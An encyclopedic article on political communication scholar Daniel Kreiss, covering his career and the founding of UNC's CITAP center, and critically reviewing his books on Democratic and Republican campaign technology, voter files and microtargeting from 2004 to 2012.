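# Daniel Kreiss: political communication scholar, from campaign technology to generative AI

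## Kreiss's training, his posts at UNC and the founding of CITAP

Daniel Kreiss is a political communication scholar at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). He studies how campaigns, parties and technology companies adopt new tools, and how this affects democratic politics. He is the Edgar Thomas Cato Distinguished Professor in UNC's Hussman School of Journalism and Media, and holds a second professorship in the university's School of Information and Library Science. He co-founded the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP), a UNC research centre that studies platforms, which are company services, such as Facebook or Google, that others use to publish, advertise and communicate.

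Kreiss now also speaks publicly about generative AI in elections. The UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *AI and the Midterm Elections* announced a CITAP panel for 7 October 2026 with Kreiss, former Biden 2024 deputy campaign manager Rob Flaherty, and several researchers who work on AI and technology policy. Kreiss came to the subject through campaigns. He was blogging about politics around 2004, and his first two books trace how the American parties built their digital operations from the early 2000s on, so he can compare new election tools with some twenty years of earlier ones. His training is in communication, though, and he knows more about what campaigns do with software than about how AI models work.

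### From Bates College to Chapel Hill

Kreiss earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Bates College, according to *Daniel Kreiss, Ph.D., M.A*, an older profile in the ExpertFile directory of experts. He then completed a master's in communication, specialising in journalism, at Stanford University in 2004. Before his academic career he worked for political and nonprofit organisations in New York City and San Francisco. He also kept an active political blog during and after his master's degree, according to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Daniel Kreiss*. He was therefore blogging about politics at about the time of Howard Dean's presidential campaign, where his first book begins.

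Kreiss also earned his doctorate, in communication, at Stanford. He then went to Yale Law School as a postdoctoral associate in law and a fellow of the Information Society Project, a centre that studies what new information technologies mean for law and society. *Daniel Kreiss*, his author page on the law and policy site Just Security, lists the Yale post immediately before his move to UNC. He remains an affiliated fellow of the project.

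Kreiss rose through the usual academic ranks at UNC. His ExpertFile profile has "Assistant Professor" in the heading and "Associate Professor" in the text, apparently because it was only partly updated, and lists no named chair. He later received the Cato professorship, which he held for a time while still an associate professor. UNC's biographies give no years for his doctorate, appointment or promotions, so the order of these steps is more certain than their dates.

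Kreiss spent part of 2019 in Berlin as a fellow of the Weizenbaum Institute, which does research on digital technology and society. According to the institute's *Fellow Daniel Kreiss* (2026), he met Ulrike Klinger there, with whom he later wrote a textbook, and Curd Knüpfer, with whom he later did research on the far right. He directs a certificate programme in political communication at the Hussman School. He also helps edit the journal *Political Communication*, as an associate editor, and *Journalism and Political Communication Unbound*, a series of books from Oxford University Press.

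### The founding of CITAP

UNC announced the new centre on 22 July 2019 and justified it by pointing to a change in where people got their news. Social media had overtaken newspapers as a news source for Americans the year before, and nine in ten Americans were getting at least some of their news digitally, according to the UNC College of Arts and Sciences' *New Carolina research center to address 21st century questions on digital information*. Alice Marwick, a communication scholar and one of the founders, said in the UNC Department of Communication's *Professor Marwick and the CITAP* (2019) that conspiracy theories, hoaxes and fake news were "all rampant".

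The four faculty members in charge were Marwick, Kreiss, Zeynep Tufekci of the School of Information and Library Science, and Deen Freelon, who applies computational methods to social media data. The nominal principal investigator was Gary Marchionini, then dean of the information school. He told Inside Higher Ed that the money would pay for one new tenure-track professor and at least three postdoctoral researchers.

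Most of that money came from the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, which gave $5 million out of a $50 million programme to build a research field around technology's effect on democracy. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, gave $750,000 and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $600,000, according to the information school's *Zeynep Tufekci on "Bringing research up to speed"*. The three gifts total $6.35 million. The Hewlett Foundation's *University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill* (2019) lists a 36-month grant to a "Center for an Informed Society", dated 2 July 2019. That was presumably a working name, which UNC dropped in the three weeks before the launch.

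The centre took about a year to build a staff. Kathryn Peters became its first executive director in July 2020. She had co-founded Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit whose TurboVote tool helps people register to vote and sends election reminders. That summer CITAP also took on its first postdoctoral fellow, Rachel Kuo, and three senior researchers: Tressie McMillan Cottom, Shannon McGregor and Francesca Tripodi. By the autumn it had 25 new affiliates from seven institutions and a workspace in a converted computer lab in Manning Hall, according to *CITAP navigates its first year*.

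CITAP studies platforms and democratic society, especially questions of power and inequality. Its researchers have worked on disinformation, far-right radicalisation, search engines, race and gender online, and technology companies' rules for political speech. The centre is openly committed to particular social goals. Its *About Us* page describes its mission as research towards "a digital future grounded in justice and equality" and lists advocacy for marginalised communities among its values. Readers who do not share these aims will want to separate the centre's findings from its recommendations, as is good practice with any policy-minded institute.

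CITAP studies some of the richest companies in the world, and it takes no core operating support from organisations that its researchers may study. Individual researchers may still accept industry money for a particular project if it does not limit the goals of the research. CITAP's *Funding and Support* lists one such case, a Facebook grant for McGregor's work on political identity. Some of the research also depends on data that platforms release at their discretion, which the centre records as in-kind support. The policy therefore protects the centre's budget from companies better than it protects individual studies, since companies can still fund a study or withhold the data it needs.

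### CITAP and Kreiss's role in 2025 and 2026

Of the four people who first led CITAP, only Kreiss is still a principal investigator there. Freelon left for the University of Pennsylvania, and neither Marwick nor Tufekci appears on the August 2026 staff list, CITAP's *People*, which names Kreiss, Tripodi, Cottom, McGregor and Meredith Clark as principal investigators. Peters left in 2023, and Kreiss served as interim executive director while Marwick led the search for a successor. Cottom, McGregor and Tripodi became principal investigators in the same round of changes, which the centre announced in *Summer 2023 personnel announcements* (2023). Corban Davis, formerly director of operations for a campus-wide UNC initiative, is now executive director and runs the centre day to day.

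Kreiss's own title is less clear. In the first half of 2026 he is "faculty director" in the January version of CITAP's *Daniel Kreiss*, the Weizenbaum Institute's April profile, and the June version of the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *Daniel Kreiss*. The August staff list has no faculty director, and in October the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy introduced him as "principal investigator within CITAP". He could hold both titles, and neither of the later pages mentions a handover. The description "principal investigator and co-founder" fits the latest evidence. He may also have given up the directorship over the summer, but that is a guess based on the title's absence from the August list.

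The centre's finances are even less clear after 2022. Knight's founding grant was for five years, which takes it to about 2024. Hewlett renewed its support in 2022, but its public record doesn't give the amount, and CITAP's list of project funders stops in that year. Media Hub's *How the Knight Foundation helps power UNC Hussman*, an article from 2024 or later, lists CITAP among the UNC initiatives that Knight supports, but gives no amount or term. These gaps are not evidence of trouble. The centre was still organising events in October 2026, and by then it had a faculty researcher who was not on the August list, Sourojit Ghosh, who studies how generative AI can harm historically marginalised communities.

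On 27 August 2026 the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver named Kreiss to an Eddie Goldenberg Research Chair of Canada in Democratic Communication, one of 64 posts in the first round of a federal scheme to recruit researchers from abroad. He starts in July 2027. The chair comes with $8 million in federal funding over eight years, with a possible four-year extension, according to the announcement by the UBC School of Journalism, Writing, and Media, *Renowned democracy scholar Daniel Kreiss joins UBC JWAM as research chair* (2026).

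Kreiss plans to use it for comparative research on democratic backsliding, the slide from democracy towards authoritarianism. In an interview for UBC's *Daniel Kreiss*, he argued that political scientists tend to treat commercial media and free expression as cornerstones of democracy, while communication scholars have collected cases of politicians using them to undermine it. He wants to study the two together, in countries where democracy held and in countries where it gave way. If he gives up his UNC posts when he moves, CITAP will have none of its four original leaders.

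### The five books

Kreiss has written or co-written five books. *Taking Our Country Back* (2012) is a history of Democratic online campaigning from Howard Dean to Barack Obama, and *Prototype Politics* (2016) explains why the two parties differed in their use of technology. He was first author of *Recoding the Boys' Club* (2020), on the experiences of women who work in political technology. *Power in Ideas*, co-written and published by Cambridge University Press, argues that political communication researchers should take ideas seriously. He wrote the textbook *Platforms, Power, and Politics* (2023) with Klinger and Bruce Mutsvairo. He also co-edited a 2024 volume on the media and the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

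### Voter files, microtargeting and campaign infrastructure

Readers of the 2012 and 2016 books need some knowledge of how an American campaign decides whom to talk to. Campaigns start with the **voter file**, a database of registered voters. Its core is the public record of each person's name, address, the elections they voted in and, in many states, their party registration. It never shows how anyone voted, because the ballot is secret. Campaigns, parties and commercial vendors add other information they have, such as notes from earlier doorstep conversations or consumer data. An analyst can use all this to estimate how likely each person is to vote and how likely they are to support the candidate.

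Take an invented candidate for a city council, with four voters on the list and a volunteer who has time for two phone calls.

| Voter | Recent elections voted in | Estimated chance of voting | Estimated support for the candidate | Note on file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 4 of 4 | 95% | 90% | Donated last year |
| Ben | 1 of 4 | 40% | 85% | None |
| Carla | 4 of 4 | 95% | 50% | Complained about bus fares |
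| Dev | 1 of 4 | 40% | 10% | None |

Ana will almost certainly vote for the campaign's candidate, so she doesn't need a call. Ben likes the candidate but often stays at home, so a reminder is worthwhile. Suppose it raises his chance of voting by five percentage points. In a two-way race, this would increase the candidate's expected margin by 0.05 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.035 votes. Reminding a thousand people like Ben would add 35 votes to the margin. The same reminder to Dev would change the margin by 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.90) and so reduce it by 0.04 votes, so the campaign doesn't contact him. Carla will vote anyway but is undecided, so the volunteer calls her about bus fares.

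Ben gets a reminder, Carla gets an argument about buses, and the other two hear nothing. This is **microtargeting**, which means using data about individuals to choose which voters get which message. It depends on accurate estimates. If the 85% for Ben is wrong and he really leans the other way, the campaign's call has helped turn out a vote for the opponent. Generative AI could write the message to Carla and a hundred variants of it, but the campaign would still need the file to know that she cares about buses.

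**Campaign infrastructure** is the databases, software, firms, training groups and trained staff that outlast a single campaign and serve later ones. After the election, the candidate's office closes, but if the volunteer saved what Carla said about bus fares to the party's shared database, next year's candidate for mayor can use it. The firm that wrote the calling software sells it to other campaigns, and the organiser who learned to run it takes a job on one of them. A party that keeps this infrastructure starts its next race with Carla's record already filled in and doesn't have to call her and ask again.

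## Taking Our Country Back: how Democrats built online campaigning, 2003 to 2008

*Taking Our Country Back* began as Kreiss's doctoral dissertation, *Taking our country back?* (Kreiss, 2010), which he completed under Fred Turner, a historian of digital utopianism. Kreiss wrote in the abstract that digital technologies "are not the primary drivers of changes in political practice", whereas many scholars then believed that cheap digital communication was itself producing new kinds of political action. He also thought that **networked politics**, his term for campaigning that organises supporters through the internet, was less democratic than its admirers supposed, because it greatly extended the power of consultants to "motivate, channel, and control electoral work".

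The book keeps the first claim and softens the second. Its title no longer has a question mark, and its subtitle no longer mentions consultants. In a 2012 talk, also called *Taking Our Country Back*, Kreiss described online campaigning as a hybrid that "combines both management and empowerment". He still thought campaigns directed their supporters, but he now gave more weight to what supporters gained.

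Kreiss interviewed campaign staff, read campaign finance filings and public documents, and volunteered for Barack Obama during the 2008 election cycle. He worked at precinct level in San Francisco, served as a "virtual precinct captain" for Laredo, Texas, and canvassed in Reno, Nevada. Sources differ on the number of interviews. *Wiring the Party* (Kreiss, 2011), a paper adapted from the then-forthcoming book, gives "over fifty", and the publisher's listing for *Taking Our Country Back* (2012) gives "more than fifty". *First Look! Daniel Kreiss, Taking Our Country Back* (Kreiss, 2012), which announced the finished book, gives "more than sixty". The higher figure is probably final, and the publisher may have kept an earlier count.

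### Howard Dean's campaign

Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, entered the race for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination in June 2003. He was an outsider with little money, but progressive bloggers who opposed George W. Bush and the Iraq war liked his politics. Kreiss found that consultants had previously used the internet as a mass medium to send messages to an audience, while Dean's staff used it to get supporters working for the campaign. His staff were the first to raise money by email routinely and to gather supporters around a blog, according to *Innovation, Infrastructure, and Organization in New Media Campaigning*, an excerpt from the book's introduction. They also built an early social networking application to help supporters find one another. The campaign set fundraising records, and thousands of its volunteers were contacting voters months before the first contest,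 in Iowa.

Every candidate had access to the same internet, but Kreiss argues that this happened on Dean's campaign partly because several of the staff had come from technology businesses and could write their own software. They were also free to experiment, and their candidate had little to lose.

Dean's staff and volunteers needed several passwords to reach data in separate systems, and the internet team had little contact with the organisers who ran the doorstep campaign. Dean won only his home state. *The Real Lessons of Howard Dean* (Hindman, 2005) lists reasons for the defeat that have little to do with technology, including doubts about whether he could win a general election and a primary electorate more moderate than party activists.

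### Rebuilding the party's data and training its staff

Dean's internet staff were in demand even as his campaign collapsed. Four of them, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Clay Johnson, Joe Rospars and Ben Self, founded Blue State Digital, a firm that sold online campaign tools and advice to Democrats and their allies. Three former members of John Kerry's internet team founded the New Organizing Institute, which trained campaign staff. It held a retreat for online campaigners in the summer of 2005 and later ran open gatherings where precinct volunteers could share experiences with party officials. Kreiss calls these firms, training groups and conferences a "circuit of political intermediaries". These organizations and events gave people who had improvised on losing campaigns a profession and shared methods.

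Dean became chairman of the Democratic Party in February 2005 and asked Self and Rospars to spend thirty days reviewing its technology. They found the national voter file in disarray. The state parties kept their own files in incompatible formats, and many of their databases had crashed during the 2004 elections. In some states, campaigns had been buying voter records from commercial vendors, who sent them on index cards six weeks before the vote. Volunteers wrote notes on their lists, but the notes often stayed in boxes at the campaign office.

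Two consultants in Iowa, Mark Sullivan and Steve Adler, had already built a better system in 2002, when they made an online voter file for two Democratic campaigns. They wrote their contract so that the state party would own the data afterwards. Since their company, Voter Activation Network (VAN), would own no data, they designed the software to take in records from any source. This made it easy for other states to adopt, and by 2006 VAN was working with 25 state parties.

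Self still had to persuade the states to share. He recalled that his instructions for his first meeting with them were to "let them yell at you for an hour or so". The national party offered to clean and store their files and pay for the software, at a cost of about $6 million, while the states kept formal ownership. Forty-five state parties signed within six months, and by 2011 only Texas and California had not joined. The party hired VAN in February 2007 to build the interface, and named the whole system VoteBuilder. A field organiser who had learned it in one state could start work in another without retraining.

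### One tool from Dean to Obama

Supporters' local groups show how a tool could pass from one campaign to another. Dean's supporters had set up hundreds of groups on YahooGroups, a free commercial service. The service worked well enough for them, but the groups could not connect with one another, and the campaign often did not know they existed.

After Dean's defeat, Democracy for America, the organisation he founded to keep his supporters together, gave Blue State Digital the rights to the campaign's own software in return for the firm's agreement to maintain and extend it. Blue State Digital rebuilt the tools as a single platform and licensed it to clients. Unusually, when one client paid for an improvement, the firm made it available to all the others. In 2005 the advocacy organisation ProgressNow, whose founder had been Dean's web strategist, paid for a replacement for YahooGroups. ProgressNow's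 members could use it to start local groups and see what other groups were doing. Staff could also see all the groups' activity and write to them directly.

The Democratic Party then hired the firm for the 2006 midterm elections. The party's version, PartyBuilder, had groups, personal fundraising pages, blogs and event planning, and it collected data on every user's activity. Hardly anyone used it. According to Zack Exley of the New Organizing Institute, friends had teased the firm's founders that "nobody is going to use it", and he thought the friends had been right. But the party had paid for a platform that presidential candidates could use the following year. PartyBuilder became the technical basis of MyBarackObama.com, where over two million people opened accounts in the 2008 campaign and set up more than 35,000 groups.

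A similar platform failed in 2006 and succeeded in 2008. Kreiss accepts that the obvious difference was Obama, and says the tools did not cause the enthusiasm for him. Michael Slaby, the campaign's chief technology officer, told Kreiss that "we didn't have to generate desire very often". In Kreiss's account, the tools turned that enthusiasm into phone calls, donations and votes. Supporters used the online calling tools to make over 30 million calls to voters in battleground states.

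Obama's rivals for the nomination had many of the same tools. All the main Democratic candidates used VoteBuilder, and Bill Richardson and Tom Vilsack also benefited from the party's investment in PartyBuilder. Kreiss attributes Obama's better use of these tools partly to how his campaign was organised. *Book Excerpt*, taken from a later chapter, describes how Rospars joined in January 2007 and became head of a separate New Media Division, equal in rank to the heads of field, finance and communications. Rospars could take disputes straight to the campaign manager. He also chose to control email, so his staff had to approve every mass message to a list that reached 13 million people. Hillary Clinton's campaign, by contrast, treated new media as a means of communication and gave it little role in field organising or fundraising.

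This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Obama's campaign differed from Clinton's in its candidate, message and need to find new voters, as well as in its organisational structure, and one nomination contest isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

### Empowerment and management

Obama's supporters could organise their own events and choose which friends to ask for money, but they could not set the campaign's strategy or policies. Kreiss calls this **structured interactivity**. In *Taking Our Country Back*, a review of Kreiss's book, Lilleker (2015) explains it as channelling supporters' energy into specific tasks. The campaign wanted donations, canvassing and turnout, and built its tools to make these easy. Staff tried to move each supporter up a "ladder of involvement", from joining the email list to giving money, attending an event and then volunteering locally.

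Volunteers can always leave, which limits how a campaign can treat them. In *crowds & collectivities in networked electoral politics*, Kreiss describes the problem of organising them too little or too much. Supporters with no direction waste their time and lose heart, but they drift away if staff issue orders or email them only to ask for money. The design of the software helped the campaign avoid both problems. The calling tool gave a volunteer a script and a set of voters, and she recorded their answers in a form that went into the campaign's data. A programmer had decided months earlier what she would say, so no manager had to tell her, and she probably never thought of the script as an instruction.

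Staff also tested emails, tracked responses and adjusted what they sent. Kreiss calls this kind of work **computational management**, which he defined in a later research brief as the use of detailed, continuous data analysis to decide everything from which voters to contact to what advertisements contain. He thought it had probably raised participation somewhat, but that its power was limited. Even in 2008, by his figures, only 63 per cent of the electorate voted, and no amount of data would turn firm Republicans into Democrats.

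The limits of this management became clear in the summer of 2008. Obama, by then the nominee, dropped his opposition to legal immunity for telecommunications companies that had helped the Bush administration with warrantless wiretapping. Angry supporters used MyBarackObama.com to organise against him, forming a group called Get FISA Right, after the surveillance law at issue. It grew to over 15,000 members and raised enough money for a YouTube video and a national cable advertisement. Obama replied in a written statement and made two senior advisers available for an online discussion, but he did not change his position. The protesters did not want John McCain to win, so they had little to bargain with, and most went back to helping the campaign.

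Kreiss takes the episode as evidence that supporters could act independently but had little say over policy. Both points seem right, though the evidence for the second is stronger. The group lost, and although it was large for a protest, it made up less than one per cent of the campaign's nearly two million active accounts.

### Organising with and without organisations

Clay Shirky, Yochai Benkler and other writers explained online politics by the falling cost of collective action. Bringing thousands of people together once took offices, staff and postage, so mainly parties and other large organisations could do it. If the internet makes it almost free, citizens can organise themselves and depend less on political elites. Iozzi and Bennet, writing about the Dean campaign, thought that candidates who adopted social networking tools risked turning their hierarchical campaigns into decentralised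 networks where supporters partly controlled the message.

Kreiss objects that this leaves out where the tools come from. A donation that takes a supporter two minutes depends on years of programming, negotiation and training, most of it done between elections, when few people are watching. Some of the activity that looked spontaneous was also planned. In *Acting in the Public Sphere*, Kreiss (2012) found that the Obama campaign used progressive blogs to pass material, often anonymously, to journalists. Readers could easily have mistaken some of this material for the work of amateurs.

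Kreiss is convincing about campaigns, but the history of the group tool partly supports his opponents. Dean's supporters organised hundreds of groups on a free service without the campaign's help or knowledge. Cheap communication can explain how they found each other, but not how a campaign four years later could direct such groups towards calls and donations on a national scale, which is the question Kreiss answers. He was also likely to find a good deal of management because he studied election campaigns, which have managers and a fixed goal. But David Karpf supports his case, having found something similar in advocacy groups such as MoveOn. According to Lilleker's review of both men's books, Karpf concluded that activists had moved to new kinds of organisation rather than abandoning organisations.

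The communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley puts even more weight on control in her related idea of "controlled interactivity". As Piazzo (2022) summarizes it in *Controlled interactivity and engagement in digitally enabled campaigns*, campaigns encourage the interactions that serve them and avoid those that might threaten their structure or goals, such as exchanges between activists and the candidate. The FISA protest doesn't fit a strong version of this view well, since the campaign's own platform made the protest easier and the candidate replied to it.

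### What the reviewers thought, and what insiders can't show

Lilleker considered the book very important, but he warned readers not to play down the campaigns' control over supporters. He wrote that volunteering was "channeled ruthlessly". He also wondered whether Dean's and Obama's emphasis on participation had created a demand for it that went unmet after the election. Kreiss had been careful to describe his subject as "electoral mobilization not transformatory politics", and his evidence largely stops before Obama took office.

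Brighton (2013), in *Book Review*, written for the London School of Economics, thought many readers would be surprised by how little of the online work involved persuasion. Most of it was about money and mobilisation. He would have liked more on the tension between keeping campaign bloggers on message and letting them sound like themselves. He also concluded from the book that online innovation may now be necessary for success but is not sufficient. Dean, Wesley Clark and Ron Paul all used the internet well and lost, which supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The claim that it may be necessary is more doubtful, because Kerry won the 2004 nomination with a much more conventional campaign.

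Interviews with insiders were a good way to recover this history, because few outsiders would have known why VAN's contract mattered or that Self spent months negotiating with state parties. But many of the interviews took place after Obama had won, and Sullivan was recalling decisions from eight years before. People can easily remember a lucky choice as a plan. Some also had a business to promote. Twenty of Blue State Digital's 22 candidates won in 2006, for example, but that was a very good year for Democrats, and the figure doesn't show that the software won any of those races. Exley's story about the unused platform and Slaby's refusal to take credit for the enthusiasm are more persuasive, because neither makes the speaker's side look good.

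Kreiss was also close to the people he studied. He had volunteered for Obama, and Delany's *New Book Traces 'The Crafting of Networked Politics'* reprints a note in which he told a progressive campaigners' email list that he hoped the book "showcases the work" of many of its members. He reports plenty of failures, and these ties don't make his account wrong, but they make the campaign finance records and other documents more valuable as a check on what his sources told him.

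Ordinary supporters are harder to see from the perspective of campaign staff. Nielsen (2009), in *The Labors of Internet-Assisted Activism*, noted that much research on the internet in elections took the view of consultants and staff, so he followed a group of local activists who had begun organising for their candidate months before the professional campaign arrived in town. Kreiss's own volunteering gave him some sense of such work, but staff could tell him much more about the people who answered their emails than about those who gave up or never joined.

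## Prototype Politics: why the two parties differed in campaign technology

Consultants in both parties agreed that George W. Bush's 2004 re-election campaign had better voter data, a stronger field operation and more advanced internet tools than John Kerry's, whose election systems collapsed in key swing states. By 2012, Barack Obama's campaign was far ahead of Mitt Romney's in technology. In *Prototype Politics*, Kreiss (2016) tries to explain why the Republicans lost their lead to the Democrats.

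The difference between the parties' campaign technology is puzzling because both faced the same changes in media and could raise enormous sums. The political scientist Larry Bartels had argued that opposing campaigns usually have similar resources and use them about equally well, so their efforts mostly cancel out. Bruce Bimber expected presidential campaigns to match each other's innovations within an election or so, as they had with radio, television and direct mail. The Republicans were also out of the White House after 2008, which many scholars thought would encourage a party to experiment.

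Part of Kreiss's answer is that a campaign cannot buy the most useful technology at short notice. He describes a shift to **technology-intensive campaigning**, in which digital media, data and analytics run through most of a campaign's work. The political scientist Pippa Norris had traced an earlier shift, from campaigns that relied on party officials and volunteers to campaigns that spent heavily on broadcast advertising and polling. Any campaign with enough money can buy television time, but it takes much longer to build a national voter file with years of canvassers' notes and a staff that knows how to use it.

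### Four factors behind a campaign's technology

*Literature Review*, part of a UNC project on North Carolina's 2016 Senate race, sorts the factors in the book's explanation into four groups: the electoral cycle, resources, organisation and infrastructure.

The electoral cycle covers conditions a campaign cannot choose, such as the state of the economy and which party holds the White House. These conditions affect the campaign's resources, meaning how much money and staff it has, and how early. Obama's staff were already setting up his re-election campaign in early 2011, while Romney first had to win a long primary. Kreiss could confirm only 23 technology staff on Romney's primary campaign, compared with 87 for Romney's campaign as a whole.

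Organisation means whom a campaign hires and how much freedom it gives them. Kreiss borrows an idea from the sociologists John Padgett and Woody Powell, who found that innovation often begins when people carry skills from one field into another. Carol Davidsen, for example, spent years in the telecommunications and cable industry before she joined Obama's 2012 campaign. There she devised the Optimizer, which used data from cable set-top boxes to target television advertising.

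Outsiders also need colleagues who understand campaigns. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had advised Obama's campaign manager that "you do not want political people", but Kreiss thinks this advice greatly undervalued such people. Eleven of the technology staff had worked together in 2008, moved to the Democratic Party or its Organizing for America project for the 2010 midterms, and returned for 2012. In *Networks and Innovation in the Production of Communication*, Kreiss and Adam Saffer later analysed the career networks of campaign staff and concluded that organisations innovate more when their members have varied backgrounds but have also worked together before.

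Infrastructure is what earlier campaigns leave behind, such as an email list that can raise money for the next candidate. It includes private firms, which can do things a party can't. Bryan Whitaker, a former technology director at the Democratic National Committee, told Kreiss that, as he understood it, the committee could not charge for its tools and reinvest the money. A private company could sell the same tools to candidates for lower offices and use the income to improve them.

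Each factor affects the others, and three presidential elections are too few to separate them.

### How a campaign becomes a prototype

These factors help to explain how a lead grows, but not why the Democrats began investing more than the Republicans after 2004. Kreiss explains that with the idea of a **prototype campaign**, which he defined in Culture Digitally's *Political Prototypes* (2013) as one that campaigners come to see as a model for future practice. Campaigns often copy single tools from one another, but a prototype offers a whole set of methods and a story about why they work.

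The process usually starts when a party loses an election that its members think it should have won. They want an explanation they can act on, and blaming the economy doesn't give them one. They therefore look for a better way to campaign, sometimes in the opponent's campaign and sometimes in one from their own side. If they settle on a campaign as a model, donors pay for similar tools and its former staff find jobs and clients.

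After Kerry's defeat, Democrats looked for a new approach and chose Howard Dean's losing primary campaign as their model. Thirteen former staff of Dean's and Wesley Clark's 2004 campaigns started 18 firms and organisations. Republicans had won, and an analytics specialist who later worked for Romney remembered "a sense of complacency" on the right. Bush's staff had done little to publicise their technology. When John McCain lost in 2008, Republicans could blame the economy and an unpopular president, so most saw no need for a new approach. Some digital consultants launched "Rebuild the Party" but gave it up in early 2010.

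A campaign can be a prototype even if it lost, or won for reasons other than its technology. Kreiss agrees with political scientists that digital media did not decide the 2008 election. His theory depends instead on Democrats having believed in the model and spent money accordingly.

This explains the timing well, but which defeats a party will regard as avoidable is hard to predict. If the only evidence is that the party changed course afterwards, the explanation is circular. The best test would be what party members said immediately after losing, but Kreiss again relies partly on later interviews.

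### Counting staff and firms

Kreiss interviewed more than 60 campaign staff for the book. With two graduate students, Scott Brennen and Christopher Jasinski, he also built a dataset of the people who worked in technology, digital media, data or analytics on presidential campaigns, including primaries, from 2004 to 2012. They started with federal campaign finance filings and the records of Democracy in Action, a nonprofit website that tracks campaign staffing, then used LinkedIn to trace people's careers.

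They identified 629 people. Democratic campaigns had hired 507 of them and Republican campaigns 123, with one person working for both. By May 2014 the Democrats among them had founded 67 firms and organisations and the Republicans 15.

Kreiss and Jasinski also used the data in an article, *The Tech Industry Meets Presidential Politics* (2016). Its conference version had slightly different numbers. Kreiss summarised them in Good Authority's *The Democratic advantage in digital, data, and analytics isn't going away easily* (2015) as 503 Democratic and 123 Republican staff, and 75 Democratic and 19 Republican firms. Some smaller counts changed more. Romney's former staff had founded eight firms according to Social Trends Institute's *Digital Strategies an Important Weapon in the Election Arsenal*, an interview with Kreiss about the conference paper, but three according to the book. Both versions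 show a large gap between the parties.

The book gives these figures for the general election campaigns:

| Campaign | Technology staff | Came mainly from technology or data work | Came mainly from other businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kerry 2004 (Democrat) | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Bush 2004 (Republican) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Obama 2008 (Democrat) | 131 | 11 | 11 |
| McCain 2008 (Republican) | 15 | 0 | 1 |
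| Obama 2012 (Democrat) | 342 | 48 | 58 |
| Romney 2012 (Republican) | 87 | 7 | 34 |

Kreiss takes the hiring numbers as evidence that Democrats were better at attracting outsiders, but Democrats hired more people of every kind. In 2012, 31 per cent of Obama's technology staff came mainly from technology or other businesses, compared with 47 per cent of Romney's. Obama's share was higher only on the narrower measure of technology and data work, at 14 per cent against 8.

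Kreiss writes that Democratic staff founded new firms at much higher rates than Republican staff, but by his own figures 13 per cent of the Democrats and 11 per cent of the Republicans became founders. The parties differed much more in how many people they hired than in what those people did before or afterwards. This fits Kreiss's argument about investment better than his argument about outsiders.

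The number of staff is also an unreliable measure of how good a campaign's technology was. Bush had six people in the dataset in 2004 and Kerry had 34, but Kreiss considers Bush's operation the better one. Republican campaigns often hire consultancies, whose employees are easy to miss in a list of campaign staff. Kreiss and Adams (2019), in *Navigating the brogrammers and the boys’ club*, extended the data to 2016 and asked Republican firms for names, which added 64 people. The earlier figures therefore probably exaggerate the Democratic lead, though Republicans agreed by 2012 that the Democrats were ahead.

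### Obama and Romney in 2012

In *Seizing the moment*, an article from the same project, Kreiss (2014) argues that the campaigns' use of Twitter showed how much organisation mattered. He interviewed six senior staff from the two campaigns and compared their accounts with archived tweets. Both campaigns included their digital director among the senior staff, but only Obama's director, Teddy Goff, had much freedom to publish.

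At the Republican convention, the actor Clint Eastwood gave a speech to an empty chair that stood for Obama. That evening Goff's team posted a photograph of the president in his own chair with the words "This Seat's Taken". Twitter users shared it nearly 60,000 times, and news articles across the country featured it. Romney's account didn't mention the speech. By the end of the campaign, 22 people had to approve everything his digital team wrote, and Zac Moffatt, his digital director, joked that the campaign had "the best tweets ever written by 17 people". The team often reused press releases because they were already approved.

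Romney's team did much better when it could plan ahead. It began rehearsing about a month before the first presidential debate, and prepared a 90-page research document and more than 200 graphics. Obama's team had not prepared this way, and Obama debated poorly. Goff complained that reporters treated Twitter as a measure of public opinion, and that one had declared Romney the winner after 40 minutes. For the second debate, Obama's staff drafted hundreds of tweets in advance. The freedom to improvise was thus most useful for events nobody had foreseen. Kreiss relied largely on Goff for the Obama side of this story, but Goff did not exaggerate the results; he thought the campaign's tweets had probably not persuaded a single voter.

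The gap in data was more serious. Obama's campaign had a 54-person analytics team and identified well-connected supporters who could approach friends the campaign found hard to reach. Romney's data system, ORCA, collapsed on election day. In a review also titled *Prototype Politics*, Lilleker described the failure as a symbol of the difference in investment between the parties.

This time the Republicans thought they should have won. Their official review of the defeat, the Growth and Opportunity Project, conceded that Democrats had "the clear edge on new media and ground game". Obama's 2012 campaign became the Republicans' prototype, as Dean's had been for the Democrats, and the Republicans began to spend heavily on data and technology.

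In May 2015 Kreiss wrote for Good Authority that the Republicans might still not catch up quickly, because the Democrats had many more people with presidential campaign experience. Fortune (2015) reported the following month that the Republicans had not closed the skill gap. Stu Trevelyan, the head of the Democratic software firm NGP VAN, said in AdExchanger's *Democrats Have High Expectations For 2016* that even Republicans admitted his side's tools were better, though he was selling those tools.

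### What data can do to voters

Kreiss thought the Democratic lead was worth having, but did not think it gave the party much power over voters. In his 2015 article, he wrote that digital media and data "do not win elections", though they make contacting voters more efficient and can bring in millions of dollars in small donations.

Donald Trump's victory the next year made many people more worried about microtargeting. In December 2017 the journal Internet Policy Review published a special issue on it. In *Political micro-targeting*, the issue's editors, Bodó, Helberger and de Vreese (2017), asked researchers to avoid both hype and "moral panics". In the same issue, Kreiss (2017) argued in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* that the evidence for widespread harmful effects was thin. Party loyalty shapes how most people vote, and campaigns find it very hard to change their minds.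 Among other research, he cited Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

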